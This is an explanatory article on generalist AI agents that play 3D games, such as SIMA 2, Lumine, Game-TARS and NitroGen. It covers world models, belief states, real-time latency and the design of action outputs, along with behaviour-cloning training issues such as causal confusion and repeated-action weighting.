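# Generalist agents trained in simulated worlds, and whether language-model policies contain or can serve as world models

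## What agents, simulators and world models are

A generalist agent is a single AI system that can carry out many kinds of task in many environments, such as a dozen different video games. Laboratories increasingly build these agents out of language models, the technology behind chatbots. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent, looks at the screen of a 3D game, follows instructions in plain language and uses the keyboard and mouse. Researchers disagree about what goes on inside such a system when it plays well. It may keep a description of its surroundings that persists as the view changes and helps it predict the effects of its actions, or it may have learned a very large number of responses to what is on the screen. The question is hard to settle partly because people use the term "world model" for several different things.

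### The loop of observation and action

An environment's state at any moment is everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, usually of only part of the state, and acts. The action changes the state, which produces a new observation. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the agent's side of this loop as a policy, π(a | h, g), which gives the probability of each action a, given the task g and the history h of past observations and actions. In a game, the observation is a screen image, the action is a key press or mouse movement, and the task is perhaps "chop down the tree". The environment's side is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

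The policy in these agents is a neural network that usually starts out as a language model. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. Engineers can also encode image patches and key presses as tokens, so the same network can learn to output key presses instead of words. The result is a language-model policy. If it takes in images and instructions and outputs actions, it is usually called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The network can process only a limited stretch of recent images, text and actions at once, which is called its context window.

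Agents are mostly trained by behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning uses recordings of people or other programs doing the task. Each recorded moment supplies a history and the action that followed, and training raises the probability that the network gives to that action. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts the task itself, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. Cloning is simpler, but Zhu points out that the network learns from histories its demonstrators produced and then has to act on histories it produces itself. A small error can therefore lead it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it errs again. Reinforcement learning can correct this and can go beyond the demonstrators, but it needs a great many trials.

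Those trials are the main reason for working in simulators, programs in which an agent can act and see the results. Some are hand-coded, like a game engine, and others are neural networks that learned from data. A robot learning by trial and error in a real kitchen breaks things, learns only as fast as it can move, and can't return the kitchen to exactly the same state for another attempt. A simulator resets at once, many copies can run in parallel, and mistakes hurt nobody. Oren Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* proposed testing agents in software such as operating systems and databases because it was cheaper than using robot laboratories. Games add variety, since each has its own controls, scenery and rules, and researchers can hold some out of training to use only for testing. The drawback for agents eventually meant for robots is the sim-to-real gap. Skills transfer badly where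 the simulator's physics differ from the world's, and accurate physics is hard to write for objects that touch or for rooms with people in them. Agents meant only for games don't have this problem.

### Three meanings of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model as a representation of the present state. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a network that turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if some simple function of its internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan, and that position is enough to determine how the robot moves. The network does not need to predict where the robot will be next, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

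Specialists in reinforcement learning usually use "world model" to mean the transition function, or a learned approximation to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any estimate of the transition probabilities with a bounded error, and prove that, under certain conditions, an agent competent at enough goals must have one encoded in its policy. For a robot cleaner, such a model has to estimate the probability of ending up under the sofa after turning left, so a record of the cleaner's position on a floor plan does not meet this definition.

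Another kind of system generates playable scenes. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the term "world model" has widened from a learned transition function to general-purpose simulators. It discusses Google DeepMind's Genie, Nvidia's Cosmos and OpenAI's video generator Sora under that heading, but notes a debate over whether systems like Sora are genuine world models. Genie infers a set of possible actions from unlabelled video, so a user can steer what comes next, which an ordinary video doesn't allow.

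A system can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Li and colleagues remark that a system like Genie does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense, because it may generate a convincing room without any simple internal representation of the room's state. A network can also track a position without predicting anything. It is clearest to reserve "world model" for a model that predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action, and to use "state representation" or "scene generator" for the other meanings. One network can be both a policy and a world model. A world-action model, for example, learns to predict actions as well as future observations or features of them.

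### Belief states and the two boxes

An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something that matters, such as an object behind a wall, under a lid or past the edge of the screen. To act well in such an environment, an agent has to use its past observations and actions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same.

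Their remedy is the belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. Suppose the belief is b, the agent takes action a, and observation o follows. The new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The term in brackets is the predicted probability of s′ before the observation is taken into account. It weights T, the chance of moving from s to s′, by the old probability of each state s the world might have been in. Multiplying by O, the probability of the observation in s′, corrects the prediction. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the agent computes its belief correctly, no further information about its past would improve its estimate of the current state.

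Suppose an agent watches a coin go into the left one of two boxes, and both lids close. At each time step, a hidden mechanism moves the coin to the other box with probability 0.1. A light then comes on over one of the boxes, and 80 per cent of the time it is the box that holds the coin. The light comes on over the right-hand box twice in a row.

| Moment | Coin on the left | Coin on the right |
|---|---|---|
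| Lids close | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One step passes | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Light on the right | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Another step passes | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Light on the right again | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The third row comes from multiplying 0.90 by 0.2, the chance of a misleading light, and 0.10 by 0.8. This gives 0.18 and 0.08, which are then each divided by their sum, 0.26. After one light the agent should still open the left box, but after two it should switch.

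A reactive policy, whose action depends only on the current or very recent observations, does much worse here. Before any light comes on, it receives the same image of two closed lids whichever box holds the coin, so over many rounds with random placement it finds the coin half the time. A policy that carries the belief forward after one step finds it 90 per cent of the time. Once the first light appears, the reactive policy can follow it and be right 80 per cent of the time, while the policy with a belief keeps its choice after a single contrary light and stays at 90 per cent.

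Remembering only the most probable state also discards the agent's uncertainty. At 0.69 to 0.31, it may well be better to wait for another light before opening anything. Kaelbling and colleagues reject this shortcut because an agent needs its uncertainty to decide when to look for more evidence. The tiger problem in *POMDP Tutorial*, a set of university teaching slides, has the same structure, with a tiger on the left or the right and a listening action that gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

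An agent can also learn about its position from its own actions, even when its observations never change. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares. The third is a goal that the agent would recognise, and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the agent starts with equal odds of being on each of the three plain squares and moves east twice without observing the goal, it should raise its probability of being on the easternmost square from 0.33 to 0.45 after the first move and to 0.74 after the second.

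A network that learns from screen images is not given the transition function T or the observation function O, and a 3D game has too many possible states to sum over. The belief state therefore serves as a standard for comparison. At best, the network carries forward some compact substitute for it.

### An old dispute

Roboticists were arguing about how much of a world model an agent needs long before language models. The early robot Shakey built a map of its surroundings, planned inside the map, and moved extremely slowly. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, concluded that "the world is its own best model" and that a robot should keep consulting its sensors. Brooks's robot Allen used sonar to dodge people and furniture, and on comparable tasks it outdid a model-building predecessor called the Cart with much less computation. Brooks objected to a complete, central model but did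 not rule out memory, and Allen had a layer that chose a goal and headed for it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, instead advocated learned models. Their system has a vision network that compresses each frame, a memory network that predicts the next compressed frame, and a small controller that chooses actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that these parts are trained one after another. In a task from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, the controller learned entirely inside the memory network's predictions and then worked in the actual game. A controller trained this way can also exploit the model's errors, which Ha and Schmidhuber countered by making the predictions noisier. Their companion paper, *World Models* (2018), says that a model can replace the real environment in training only if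 it is accurate and complete enough for the problem at hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a design that Schmidhuber published in 1990.

The slogans probably exaggerate the disagreement. A stored model adds little when an agent can easily look again, as Allen could by taking another sonar reading of a wall. It is more useful when the two lids are closed, because looking again shows only the lids.

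### Four tests

Brooks called the question of who was right empirical. For a neural network, that question splits into four, and the boxes make each one concrete.

- Persistence: does the information remain after it leaves view? Researchers often check with a probe, a small model that they train to read a chosen quantity, here "left" or "right", from another network's internal activations. Li and colleagues add a condition that is easy to overlook. If an equally simple probe could read the answer straight from the input, finding it inside the network shows little. An old frame still sitting in the context window is part of the input.
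- Prediction: does the information predict what comes next, such as what the agent will observe when a lid lifts?
- Action: does the prediction change with the action considered? Lifting the left lid should lead to a coin and lifting the right lid to an empty box. A video predictor that never receives the action cannot make this distinction; as Zhu explains, it averages over whatever behaviour its data contain.
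- Use: does the policy act on it? Information can sit in a network without affecting the output. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on Amazon reviews in which one neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased. Researchers fixed that neuron at zero and got negative text, then at one and got positive text. The equivalent here would be to overwrite "left" with "right" and see which box the agent opens.

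Information that passes the tests of persistence, prediction and action is a persistent predictive state. A policy could have such a state and still fail the test of use.

Researchers disagree about how far good behaviour alone is evidence of a world model. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues say a policy has a world model if an algorithm can recover the model from the policy's choices, regardless of the network's internal structure.

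### Three kinds of interface

One meaning of "world-model interface" is that kind of recovery, which reads predictions out of a network that still serves as a policy. Richens and colleagues give the policy a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways and record which one it chooses. The choice is evidence about which outcome is more likely, and enough such choices yield an estimate of the transition probabilities.

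A language model can also be the simulator. Given a description of a state and an action, it writes out the next state, so errors in the simulation are errors in the model's predictions. Zhu lists several such systems for web browsing, including WebDreamer, which predicts the effects of actions to help the agent plan.

In another arrangement, the language model directs a separate simulator, which computes the consequences. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* for combining the two because language models can break a task into steps but often make physically impossible predictions, whereas learned world models are better at physics but poor at following open-ended instructions. Combining them adds a second possible source of error. If the simulated coin turns up in the wrong box, the simulator may have computed the transition incorrectly, or the language model may have given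 it the wrong command.

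## How a language model is made to act in a 3D world

A language model that can explain how to chop down a tree in a game may still be unable to do it. Google DeepMind gave a set of game tasks to ordinary versions of Gemini, its family of chat models. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the technical report on the agent, reports that a small model completed 3.2 per cent of the tasks and a large one 7 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts. To turn such a model into an agent, engineers train it further (see the next section) and connect its text output to a keyboard and mouse.

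### One cycle of SIMA 2

Suppose a player types "chop down the tree" while SIMA 2 is playing Valheim, a Viking survival game. The agent then repeats this cycle:

1. The game sends a colour image of the screen at 720p, or 1280 by 720 pixels. SIMA 2 gets no other information from the game, such as map coordinates or a list of nearby objects.
2. The image joins a history of recent images, the player's earlier messages, and the agent's own earlier reasoning and replies. The current instruction is in the prompt.
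3. A fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller and faster Gemini models, continues this sequence with structured text. The text may contain private reasoning, a message to the player, actions, or a mixture, and the model chooses which at each step.
4. A parser, an ordinary program with fixed rules, turns the action part into presses of any of 96 keys, mouse clicks, and mouse movements relative to the current position.
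5. These actions form a chunk, a short sequence that runs in the game. The latest screen image then enters the history and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 is ordinary language modelling. Call the history h, the instruction g and the output tokens y₁ to yₙ. The model gives an output the probability

π(y | h, g) = p(y₁ | h, g) × p(y₂ | y₁, h, g) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, h, g)

This is the policy π(a | h, g) from the previous section, with the action spelled out as tokens. The model picks one token at a time, and each pick affects the ones after it. If it writes some reasoning r before the action a, the action can therefore depend on that reasoning:

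π(r, a | h, g) = π(r | h, g) × π(a | r, h, g)

ByteDance Seed's *Lumine* (2025) gives a complete example of an action format. Lumine is an agent that plays Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, and one of its actions might be:

`92 0 0; Shift W; Shift W; Shift W; F W; F W; F`

The three numbers move the mouse 92 units to the right, with no vertical movement or scrolling. Each of the six groups after them lists the keys to hold for 33 milliseconds. A key stays down while it appears in consecutive groups, and the parser releases it when it is missing from the next one. Here, the character turns towards a treasure chest, sprints (Shift and W) for 100 milliseconds, opens the chest (F) while still moving, and then stops. The whole string covers 200 milliseconds, the interval at which Lumine receives new images.

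Chunking lets a model that runs five times a second control keys thirty times a second, but the agent gets no feedback within a chunk. Lumine outputs the F keypress before any image shows that the character has reached the chest. This takes some anticipation, but over a fifth of a second a well-learned response would work as well as a prediction.

### Speed and model size

Commercial games keep running while the model computes. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, games researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

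A simple calculation shows why. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose the agent captures one image per chunk, and a chunk lasts c milliseconds. The model needs a fixed time F to receive and process the image, and then t milliseconds to write each token. It writes one token for every 10 milliseconds of play, and the chunk starts once all its tokens are ready. The delay from image to first key press is

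L = F + t × c/10

If the model handles one image at a time, its response time L can't be longer than the interval c between images, or there will be gaps in which no keys are pressed. The slowest reaction takes c + L, because the model won't see an enemy that appears just after one image until the next image, up to c later, and then takes L to respond.

| Model's speed | Chunk | Image to first key | Slowest reaction | Room for written reasoning |
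|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, then 3 ms per token | 120 ms | 116 ms | 236 ms | 1 token |
| 80 ms, then 3 ms per token | 400 ms | 200 ms | 600 ms | 66 tokens |
| 160 ms, then 6 ms per token | 400 ms | 400 ms | 800 ms | none |
| 320 ms, then 12 ms per token | any length | longer than the chunk | cannot keep up | none |

Halving the model's speed more than triples its longest reaction time, from 236 to 800 milliseconds, because the slower model also needs longer chunks. At a quarter of the original speed, the model takes 12 milliseconds to write the token for each 10 milliseconds of play, so it can't keep up however long the chunks are. At full speed, a longer chunk gives the model time to write a sentence or two of reasoning, but makes it react much more slowly even when it writes none.

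Lumine's measured times are close to those of the fast model. It has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and needs about 104 milliseconds for network traffic and image processing, then 3.1 milliseconds per token. It runs each group of keys as soon as the semicolon after it arrives, so it presses the first keys about 114 milliseconds after the image. By the same reasoning as in the table, its slowest reaction should be about 314 milliseconds. *Lumine* puts human visual reaction time at 200 to 250 milliseconds. When the agent writes out reasoning first, the delay rises to 234 milliseconds, which is longer than the chunk and leaves a brief pause. The system is 25 times faster than its unoptimised version, partly because the model is spread across four graphics processors.

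Keeping past images in context also uses many tokens. One image takes up about 1,200 tokens in Lumine, so the 20 most recent images take up about 24,000. Google DeepMind explains in *SIMA 2* (2025), its public announcement of the agent, that SIMA 2 has a short memory because it needs a limited context window to respond quickly.

Much smaller networks can react much faster. *Faynt* (2026) describes policies for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, which runs at 60 frames per second and so allows 16.67 milliseconds per decision. A policy with 10 million parameters takes 5.2 milliseconds and one with 75 million takes 8.7. These networks receive the game's state directly, though, so they don't have to interpret an image.

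Another approach is to train the policy to expect a delay. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained SIMA 1, SIMA 2's predecessor, to match each image with the actions a person took slightly later. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a policy trained with a simulated three-second delay. The policy's input includes the queue of actions it has already committed to. Such training favors anticipation, because the right key to press depends on where things will be when the keypress takes effect.

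Researchers measure how delay affects a model's play by running a game both with and without pauses while the model computes. In the continuous version of *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which two models defuse a bomb together, every token they write uses up time on the bomb's clock. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on four other benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points when the games paused and 17.6 when they didn't. An agent with only eight billion parameters scored lower than Sol with pauses, at 33.9, but higher without them, at 29.5. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) introduced a benchmark that controls the clock explicitly, with a similar result. According to the survey, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response and beat a faster model in five of six types of game when they paused. When the games kept running,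 it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with the faster model's 13.51.

But speed alone is not enough. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took three to four seconds per decision and succeeded about 42 per cent of the time, while OpenAI Decisions took 1.1 seconds and succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. How much delay hurts a model also depends on how fast the situation changes. *OmniGameArena* (2026) adds each model's measured delay back into the game. In the solo games tested this way, two of four models improved, one stayed about the same and one got worse. In two-player matches, the same delays left each player time for only about 18 actions instead of 42, and many games ended in low-scoring draws.

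### Other ways to produce actions

SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, but other agents have used different outputs, and each makes some things easier and others harder.

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, turn all of an agent's inputs and outputs into a single stream of tokens. Their agent, Gato, cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, represents button presses as whole numbers, and sorts continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, into 1,024 bins. Each time step consists of observation tokens, a separator, and action tokens, which Gato generates one at a time. This makes it easy to add new kinds of task, and the same network could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Reed and colleagues kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time. Its context window held only 1,024 tokens, and a single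 image of 128 by 128 pixels uses 64 of them. To show Gato which control task to perform, they usually had to prompt it with a recorded demonstration. Gato was trained to predict only text and actions, so it didn't learn to predict its next image.

SIMA 1 was made of several specialised networks. Two pretrained vision networks processed the image, one trained to match images with text and the other to predict video. Other networks combined the vision networks' output with the instruction and a memory of earlier steps, and a final network produced eight actions at a time. This design could use knowledge from internet images without writing out each key press as text. However, it could not reply to a player, and its vocabulary was limited to that of its gameplay recordings because it learned language from scratch. Abi Raad and colleagues mostly trained it on instructions that take less than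 about ten seconds to carry out.

They also had to stop the picture from drowning out the instruction. An agent that finds a knife, a carrot and a chopping board in front of it can guess what to do without reading anything. SIMA 1 therefore computed a score for each action twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

final score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without)

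If the instruction "pick up the knife" raises an action's score from 1 to 2, and λ is 1, the final score is 3. An action whose score comes only from the scene gets no boost.

ByteDance Seed's *Game-TARS* (2025) returns to text but reduces the actions to three basic operations: move the mouse by a given amount, click a button, and press one or more keys. Many earlier agents used commands specific to one game, or higher-level ones such as dragging an icon between two points. The basic operations work in any game and in desktop software, so recordings from all of them can go into one training set. However, the agent has more to learn, because the same mouse movement may turn the camera a little in one game and a lot in another, and it has to work out the scale from the effects of its recent movements. After much practice with the space bar, the model may also press it to jump even when the prompt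 says that the up arrow does that, so its developers randomly reassigned keys during training. The basic operations did better than higher-level commands only with more than ten billion tokens of training data.

Many vision-language-action models for robots attach a separate action generator to the language model. One common kind uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers in place of the actions and adjusts all of them together, over several steps, until they form a plausible sequence. The generator learns to make these adjustments by training on real actions mixed with noise. This method suits smooth movements, such as a slight tilt of a joystick, and the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of actions. *Lumine* argues that in games a separate generator wastes the good deal that a language model has already learned about what keys and mouse movements mean, because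 the generator has to learn this from scratch. Robot commands carry little such meaning, so less is lost by training a new generator for a robot.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) adapts GR00T N1, a robot model of this kind, by removing the language part. The resulting model takes in one image of 256 by 256 pixels and produces 16 successive gamepad actions in 16 adjustment steps. Each action consists of 16 buttons and 4 joystick values, so the model produces 320 values at a time. Removing language let the developers train it on gameplay videos that nobody had annotated with instructions, but it also means that players can't tell the model what to do. The model has no memory of earlier images, so it is a reactive policy in the strict sense. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it more images, but they chose tasks in which the first image makes the goal clear,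 so the result is little evidence about games where something important is out of view. They also paused each game while the model computed and left real-time play to future work.

These agents differ in size, training data and games as well as in their outputs, so their scores can't show which output is best.

### What language adds

SIMA 2 processes images, words and actions in one stream of tokens, so a player can give it more than a simple command, and it can reply. It confirms requests, reports when it has finished, and can ask about ambiguous instructions. It sometimes has to explore to answer a question. In the space game No Man's Sky, a player asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. SIMA 2 walked over to one, read the on-screen text, and reported that they seemed to be plants containing carbon.

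SIMA 2 can also follow kinds of instructions that its gameplay training didn't include. The gameplay recordings were in English, but it can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and it treats an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. When the agent was given a rough sketch of a tree and asked to find one and do something appropriate with it, it found a tree and chopped it down. A player can also mark a place or a path on an image of the game, which is often easier than describing it.

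The evidence for all of these abilities consists of examples. The SIMA Team measured how often the agent completed written instructions, but not how often it understood a sketch or asked a question when it should have. Google DeepMind says using SIMA 2 feels more like working with a companion than giving commands, but this describes its own testers' experience, not the result of a controlled study.

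The SIMA Team found that the fully trained agent scored 8.4 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4 per cent lower on a mathematics test and 19.5 per cent lower on a test of advanced science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop in science. None of the three tests covers conversation or following instructions in a game, which matter more here.

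SIMA 2 can also write out its reasoning before it acts. When told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it wrote that this must be the red house down the street and went there. Lumine also writes out its reasoning, but only when needed. It begins each output with a token that marks what follows as either a thought or an action, and it tends to produce thoughts when the situation changes suddenly or a task is complete. In its training recordings, thoughts average 37 tokens and occur about every three seconds.

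Such examples don't clearly show whether the reasoning guides the action. SIMA 2 might have gone to the red house without writing anything. Its training examples don't resolve this, because Gemini Pro, a larger Gemini model, wrote their reasoning afterwards to fit recordings of successful play. *Game-TARS* reports a related problem with people who explained their thoughts aloud as they played. Some stopped playing while they talked, so much of their reasoning had no matching action. The developers generated new thoughts and kept only those after which the model predicted the player's actual next action. This makes a connection more likely, but a more direct test would be to change "red" to "blue" in SIMA 2's reasoning and see which house it goes to. This would apply the previous section's test of use to written text instead of a network's internal activity.

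### A larger model giving the instructions

Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 on Flash-Lite for speed, although Gemini Pro is generally more capable. The SIMA Team also tried combining the two. Gemini Pro periodically takes in the recent video and generates a plain-language instruction, which SIMA 2 carries out through its usual cycle. Gemini Pro also generates a summary that becomes part of its next input. SIMA 2 can keep playing while Gemini Pro runs, so the larger model's delay doesn't hold up the key presses.

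In one demonstration, SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro built a campfire by following a diagram with several steps. In another, a player told them to do the opposite of every later instruction. The agent then stayed on the ground when asked to jump and opened the inventory when asked to close it. SIMA 2 on its own tends to follow the latest instruction and forget earlier ones. The pair also played a guessing game, exploring and asking questions to work out which object the player had in mind. The SIMA Team gives no success rates for the arrangement, so it is unclear how often it works or how much Gemini Pro adds.

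The division has two weaknesses. An instruction can be out of date by the time it arrives, and it is hard to single out one object among many in words. Luo and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent, ROCKET-1, that addresses the second problem by having the larger model mark a region of the image, which the agent then tracks as the view changes. *Lumine* notes that training both levels together is also difficult, because each has to keep adapting to changes in the other. An advantage of the SIMA 2 arrangement is that engineers can replace Gemini Pro with a newer model without retraining SIMA 2.

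TaskFrame, another two-level system, pairs a planning model with a fast controller. Luo and colleagues report that it succeeded in 51 per cent of its Minecraft fights, compared with 31 per cent for a single vision-language-action model. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gap may not come from separating planning from control.

The lower level can be a program instead of a neural network. In *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a small program that plays on its own until some event triggers another call to the model. In a spaceship-flying game, a model that chose one action per call lost its ship before it responded. With AutoPILOT, the model lost three times, then handed control to a program it had written and won 86 seconds after the start.

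## How these agents are trained

Without further training, Gemini Flash-Lite and Pro completed only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of SIMA 2's tasks. *SIMA 2* concludes that current models do not learn to act competently in a 3D world from their text and image data, and that developers have to train this ability explicitly.

A year later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) qualified that conclusion. It tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Success varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra played a melody on a toy piano successfully every time. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher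 rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into the washing machine.

The two tests worked differently. The Gemini models had to answer a prompt with correctly formatted key presses. Astra worked inside a coding agent, a program that lets a model write and run code, and had five practice episodes for each task. It then kept only its notes and code, which it used in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Its weights stayed the same, but code it had debugged during practice could handle much of the movement. Time limits also matter, because some SIMA tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, needed three to four seconds for a single decision in Realtime-Bench.

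A strong general model can now do a lot without task-specific training if it has code, practice and time. That doesn't show that it could play Valheim through a keyboard. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues varied the interface, giving language models several levels of control from direct motor commands upward. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places on its index of robot control, ahead of every purpose-built system, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

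### Demonstrations and their labels

Most of SIMA 2's training data consists of recordings of people playing seven commercial games and three research simulators. In one method, a single person plays freely and later adds descriptions of what they were doing to particular frames. In another, one person, the "Setter", watches the screen and gives instructions, and a second, the "Solver", uses the controls to carry them out. The SIMA Team also recorded short exercises with a fixed starting point and an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe". Engineers then cut most of the recordings into spans, each with one instruction and the corresponding images and actions.

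Descriptions written afterwards can misstate what caused an action. Suppose a red chest near the start of a game contains gold 20 per cent of the time, and a blue chest further away contains gold 60 per cent of the time. Players who are wandering open the red chest in 90 recordings out of 100 and the blue one in the other 10. If someone then labels every recording that ended with gold "find gold", an average of 18 labelled recordings will show the red chest and 6 will show the blue one. A policy that imitates them will go to the red chest three times out of four, although the blue one is three times as likely to contain gold.

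Every label in this example is true, but the labels describe what happened, and the policy will treat them as the reasons for what the player did. If a Setter says "find gold" at the start, a Solver who knows the game will walk to the blue chest.

SIMA 2's players described their own recordings and could often remember what they had intended, so most of their labels are probably better than these. *SIMA 2* still warns that the descriptions are not causally tied to the player's intent. The live method avoids this problem but requires two people for every hour of play. *SIMA 2* doesn't compare agents trained on the two kinds of recording, so the size of the effect is unknown.

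Recordings of play also lack the private reasoning and much of the conversation that SIMA 2 is supposed to produce. The SIMA Team therefore made "bridge data", a fairly small set of successful recordings to which Gemini Pro added dialogue and reasoning after the fact. The examples include correcting a mistake, following several instructions in order and relying on memory. Some contain steps with no key presses, so that the agent learns to stand still once it has finished.

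This reasoning is also labeled in hindsight. *Game-TARS* describes reconstructing a player's thoughts afterward as nearly impossible, so its developers had players think aloud at least three times a minute. Speech recognition transcribed the audio, and a language model cleaned up the text. The developers then moved each thought next to the later action it seemed to explain best, which reintroduces some guesswork.

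### Behaviour cloning and the repeated action

SIMA 2's first training stage is behaviour cloning. If aₜ is the player's action at step t, hₜ the history and g the instruction, training reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes training a policy to imitate players as ordinary supervised learning. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gave the player's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. SIMA 2's training set also contains some of Gemini's non-game data, which the SIMA Team found crucial for preserving the model's other abilities.

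Cloned policies can drift into situations that no demonstrator met. A method called DAgger deals with this by letting the policy play and asking an expert for the right action in the situations it reaches, so an expert must be available during training. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes a competition entry whose developers had no such expert, and the rules barred them from adding data. The entry used cloning alone and came fifth of ten finalists.

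A policy can also learn to predict the recorded actions from something that accompanies them rather than from what the player was responding to. Researchers call this failure causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025) gives the example of an Atari game in which the training images include an indicator of the player's previous action. The policy may learn to repeat that action, and then fail badly when it has to play.

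Agents that read their own past actions can learn to repeat the last one and ignore the image. Game-TARS acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and someone running across a field holds the same key for many steps. *Game-TARS* found that over 90 per cent of actions repeated the one before, so a network can predict most actions correctly by copying. But a policy that does this is likely to keep walking into a wall once it starts.

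The remedy gives each repetition less weight in the loss:

L = −Σₜ ωₜ log P(aₜ | Hₜ), with ωₜ = (1/2)^(kₜ − 1)

Here Hₜ is the history of images and actions, and kₜ is the number of consecutive steps, up to and including the current one, with the same action. A new action has a weight of 1, its first repetition 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. If a player holds W for ten steps and then presses F, equal weights would give the F step one eleventh of the total. With the decaying weights, the ten W steps add up to almost 2 and the F step has a weight of 1, so the F step gets about a third of the total.

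| Measure | Equal weights | Decaying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all recorded steps | 59% | 47% |
| Accuracy on steps where the action changed | 12% | 39% |
| Success in exploring and handling objects | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Success in fights | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in menus and crafting | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The policy that predicted the recordings less accurately played better, most clearly in fights, though it gained only about one percentage point in exploration. Accuracy on recorded play is therefore poor evidence that an agent follows what is happening around it, since a policy that hardly uses the image can score well.

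Other remedies also have drawbacks. The training data for VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent, left out the steps in which the player did nothing, but waiting is sometimes the right action. *GABRIL* uses human gaze to direct the network towards the parts of the image that matter, which requires recording where people look.

### Actions recovered from public video

Recording paid players is slow. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) needed 14 people and a month to collect 335 hours of gameplay across 31 games. The internet has far more, but ordinary videos don't show which keys the player pressed.

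Some do show it. Certain players, originally people trying to finish games as fast as possible, display a picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen that lights up as they press its buttons. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such video to train NitroGen, and recovered the actions in three steps:

1. A matching program compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common gamepads, finds the best match, and crops that part of the screen.
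2. A neural network reads two successive frames of the cropped picture. It places each joystick on an 11-by-11 grid and marks each button as pressed or not. Its training data consisted of eight million frames on which the developers had drawn gamepads themselves, so they knew the right answers.
3. A filter keeps only stretches in which the player was doing something for at least half of the time steps. Without it, the trained agent chose to do nothing too often. About 55 per cent of the data survived, or 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

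To test the network, the developers recorded six games along with the true controller inputs. It got 96 per cent of button states right on average, and its average R² for joystick positions was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The data has other errors, because the gamepad picture lags slightly behind the player's hands and the same button can do different things for players who have changed their settings. The filter also throws away long waits, so NitroGen has the same gap as VPT, though a smaller one.

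The gamepad picture in the corner of the screen doesn't appear in a real game, so the developers blacked it out before training. Otherwise, NitroGen could have learned to read the buttons from it, much as the Atari policy did with its indicator.

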